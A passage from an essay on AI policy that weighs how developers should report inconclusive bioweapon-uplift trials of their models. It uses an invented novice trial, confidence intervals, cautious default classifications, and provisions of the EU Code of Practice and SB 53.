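The regulator can now see that "probably not" is based on six people who succeeded, and can work out how much a bigger trial would help. The table shows what the interval would be if the success rates stayed at 6.7% and 13.3%.

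| Novices in each group | Approximate 95% interval (percentage points) | What the trial would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −8 to +22 | Neither "no effect" nor material help |
| 100 | −2 to +15 | Neither "no effect" nor material help |
| 300 | +2 to +11 | "No effect" |
| 1,000 | +4 to +9 | "No effect" and material help |

Even 300 people in each group wouldn't be enough to answer the developer's own question if the true difference is close to 7 points. On Active Site's schedule of 39 four-hour sessions, those 600 people would together spend about 94,000 hours in the laboratory. A regulator should know this before demanding a firm "no".

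The developer will be tempted to describe its strong points in detail and its weak ones briefly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with the STREAM checklist and found that all of them had room to improve. The reports were generally weaker at providing examples of test material and describing the conditions under which testers drew out the model's abilities. A biologist would need to see the test task to judge whether it resembles anything dangerous.

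Even the word "novice" needs explaining, because a model might help some people counted as novices much more than others. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, although most had little biology experience. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy for its written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience for its coding tasks.

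If this version is wrong, an outsider could demonstrate it by running the larger trial or by showing that the stand-in task requires a skill an attacker could do without. The developer has also committed to a result that would change its answer.

### "Not available" with a reason

> Not available: tested without a conclusion. In a trial using a harmless stand-in task, two of 30 novices succeeded without the model and four of 30 with it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8 to +22 percentage points, so we can't say whether the model gives material help. We have no other evidence on this question and have not planned a larger trial.

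The regulator gets nearly the same evidence as it would from the derivation, but loses the developer's opinion. This is a real loss because the developer's staff have used the model for months, and their best guess is probably better than an official's. But leaving the opinion out also removes the risk that someone will copy "probably not" into a spreadsheet without the word "probably".

The last two sentences of the entry are at least as useful as the numbers. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether the developer was withholding a worse result or was about to resolve the question. As in Dye's model of disclosure, readers should trust a blank less if they think the developer knows more.

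A developer that prefers an inconclusive result could almost guarantee one by keeping its trials small. With ten people in each group, even an increase from one success to four would give an interval from about −6 to +66 percentage points. The developer could truthfully report that the trial was inconclusive, even though it had designed the trial to make almost any result inconclusive.

The claims in this entry are about the developer, not about whether the model is dangerous, so no discovery about the model could refute them. An invoice for a second trial, or a memo in which the company's biologists describe the model as very useful to beginners, would show that "no other evidence" was false. An investigator can look for such documents without settling any question of biology.

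### "Not available" with a cautious default

> This result is not available because we tested the model without reaching a conclusion (the figures and reason are the same as above). Under the default classification, we treat the model as giving material help, so it blocks requests about the listed hazardous techniques except from laboratories we have vetted. The default will apply until a trial gives a 95% interval entirely below +10 points.

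The regulator learns everything it would from the previous entry, plus what the developer will do while the answer is unknown. Some developers already classify models this way as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

The condition in the last sentence largely determines whether the developer will bother to test again. If the model gives novices no help, a trial with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of meeting the condition. If it raises their success rate by 5 points, which is still below the threshold, the developer would need about 520 people in each group for the same chance. The developer could therefore afford the trial needed to get out of the default for a harmless model, but probably not for a borderline one.

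If a developer loses few sales because of the default's filters, it may accept the default and stop testing. If the filters drive away drug companies, the developer has a reason to report a firm "no" from a trial that provides little evidence. A regulator would therefore have to examine "no" at least as closely as "not available".

A default is a decision about how to treat the model, so nobody can prove it false, but a larger trial could show that it was unnecessary. Outsiders can already test the entry's claim that the filters block the listed requests.

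### Should developers be allowed to leave the question open?

One reason to allow "not available" is that a forced answer tells a regulator little. If the form accepts only "yes" or "no", the developer with 30 novices in each group gives the same answer as one with 1,000. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* favours compulsory estimates. It calls the code's requirements for risk modelling and estimation a major advance on current practice, and notes that modelling makes explicit how a model could cause harm. This is a good reason to require the analysis but a weaker reason to require a verdict, because the code accepts one as short as "moderate".

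When developers report gaps honestly, regulators can also direct testing to where it is needed. Suppose seven developers run the invented trial on similar models and all get the same result. If they all tick "no", the regulator has seven reassuring answers. If they instead report an inconclusive trial with its figures, the regulator can pool the results, with 210 novices in each group. The pooled interval is about +1 to +12 points, which is decent evidence that models of this kind give some help. In practice the models and tasks would differ, so the pooled estimate would be rougher.

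Independent evaluators could also investigate the gaps. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to give an adequate number of them free access to models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. But developers send their full reports only to the AI Office, so the evaluators may never learn of a gap unless it appears in the public summary.

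The remaining argument is that false precision misleads. In the invented trial, one more success without the model and one fewer with it would have erased the difference, so "6.7 points" sounds far more exact than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the follow-up to Barnett and Thiergart's paper, notes that arguments for a model's safety often assume that a capability absent from the tests is unlikely to cause harm. A developer that writes "not available" doesn't have to make that assumption.

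Microsoft made a related complaint about the third draft of the EU code. That draft would have required developers to forecast a model's capabilities and risks four weeks after notifying the authorities, often before training had finished. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argued that such assessments would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture" of the model, and it wanted the requirement removed. Letting developers write "not yet tested, results due in May" would have addressed this complaint while still telling the regulator when to expect results.

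The most serious objection is that allowing an open gap rewards developers for not testing. A developer that ran no trial can write "not available" as easily as one that spent months on a trial, and can save a good deal of money. Making developers choose between "not tested" and "tested without a conclusion" helps readers, but doesn't by itself make testing worthwhile for developers.

Microsoft argued that developers should be free to decide whether to use outside testers, because the science of evaluation is young and few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks. Both observations are fair, but they support a narrow exception to a testing requirement at least as well as they support making outside testing optional. The final code includes such an exception, which a developer can use if, for example, an early public call open for 20 business days finds nobody qualified.

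Critics can also object that "not available" may hide a known danger. A developer might have no formal trial but plenty of worrying reports from its own testers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes a report commissioned by California's governor, which warned that companies can "distort public understanding despite available evidence". The report used tobacco as its example and recommended independent verification. A rule can reduce the risk of concealment by requiring developers to disclose whatever partial evidence they have, as American securities law does when a company omits a fact it can't obtain, but someone still has to check that they complied.

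Finally, the release may go ahead whatever the developer writes. ARI points out that California's SB 53 doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk even after identifying one in a model already on the market. This is a strong criticism of SB 53, but forbidding "not available" wouldn't fix the problem, because it applies just as much to a developer that answers "yes, the model is dangerous". Signatories of the EU code, by contrast, may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise they have to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then reassess it.

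Barnett and Thiergart go further by proposing a halt when assumptions are unjustified. In the invented case, this could stop a harmless model because its developer had recruited 60 people instead of several hundred. It would also make "not available" the worst answer for a developer to give, so the developer would look for a way to write "no". If the outside experts reviewing its justifications were lenient, the gaps would disappear from the reports even though no one had learned more about the model.

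A regulator therefore has to set the consequences of all the answers together. If "not available" leads to lighter duties than "yes", developers with bad results will choose it. If it leads to much heavier duties than a poorly supported "no", developers with no results will answer "no" instead. The cautious default removes the first incentive because it requires the same safeguards for "not available" as for "yes". To address the second, the regulator needs the power to reject a poorly supported "no" and apply the default itself.

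### Combining the rules

Requiring developers to run a minimum test before they may leave a gap largely answers the objection about not testing. The rule could require at least 100 novices in each group, a task approved by outside biologists, and a main outcome registered in advance. With the same success rates, the invented developer would still get an inconclusive interval of −2 to +15, but it couldn't have engineered an inconclusive result by recruiting only 20 people.

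Microsoft would probably object to this much detail. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, it argued that requiring a set percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods at the expense of better ones. (An entry in Germany's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), shows that Microsoft sent this paper to the country's economy ministry in February 2025 and its comments on the third draft in April.) Microsoft's concern is reasonable in a field that changes every few months. A regulator could address it by accepting any test that an independent reviewer considers at least as informative as the minimum.

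Time is a harder constraint. The final EU code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. Active Site's trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, not counting preparation and analysis. Requiring such a trial before every release would delay many products. To avoid the delay, the developer would have to start the trial on an early version of the model or finish it after release with the default in place.

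Testers can learn more from the same number of people by recording how far each one gets. In Active Site's trial, the group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps. For each task, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further. They did much of this analysis after the fact, and getting further isn't the same as finishing. But a regulator who saw only "four out of 77 and five out of 76" would have missed this evidence. A minimum test should therefore require step-by-step records, with the method of analysis fixed in advance.

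The records could be hazardous, since a list of where novices got stuck and which answers got them moving again would be useful to an attacker. They belong in a confidential annex. Microsoft objected to the second draft's documentation requirements, citing both trade secrets and hazardous information. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the final code but still cited possible exposure of trade secrets as a concern, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025).

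An annex that only the regulator sees would resolve most of this, provided the regulator can keep it secure. But the developer shouldn't be able to disclose the gap only in the annex. "Tested without a conclusion" reveals no laboratory technique or trade secret, so it can always appear in the public report, along with the number of people in the trial.

An expiry date on an incomplete assessment would stop the gap from becoming permanent. Microsoft opposed six-monthly reports on whether developers' safety measures were adequate and whether developers were following them, arguing that the reports would create redundant paperwork and take engineers away from safety work. It preferred updates after major changes in a model's risk. Küsters, by contrast, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the code, under the influence of big US technology companies, could end up merely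 legitimising what companies already did. Microsoft's argument has some force against repeating a completed assessment, but much less against setting a deadline for one that the developer never finished.

The final code comes close to setting such a deadline in one place. If a developer has relied on an older reference model to show that its new model is safe, and the older model loses its status as safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or assess the new model in full. The requirement to update model reports every six months is looser, because a developer can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or if it will release a more capable model within a month. A developer could therefore leave a question about an unchanged model open indefinitely, or keep replacing its models before anyone answered the question about the last one.

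To prevent this, a gap should pass to the next model in the series until a test closes it. Under all these rules together, the invented developer's public entry might read:

> We list this result as not available because our test was inconclusive (100 novices in each group; interval −2 to +15 percentage points). We treat the model as if it gives material help and block the listed requests. We will report results from a larger trial by September 30, 2027. If we miss that deadline, we will restrict all biology use of the model to vetted laboratories. This gap and its deadline also apply to any model that replaces this one. The AI Office has the step-by-step records.

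A developer that can't recruit enough people before the deadline may be tempted to declare a weak result conclusive. It could save some of the cost by sharing a trial with its competitors, but the result would then cover several models and might not hold for the most capable of them.
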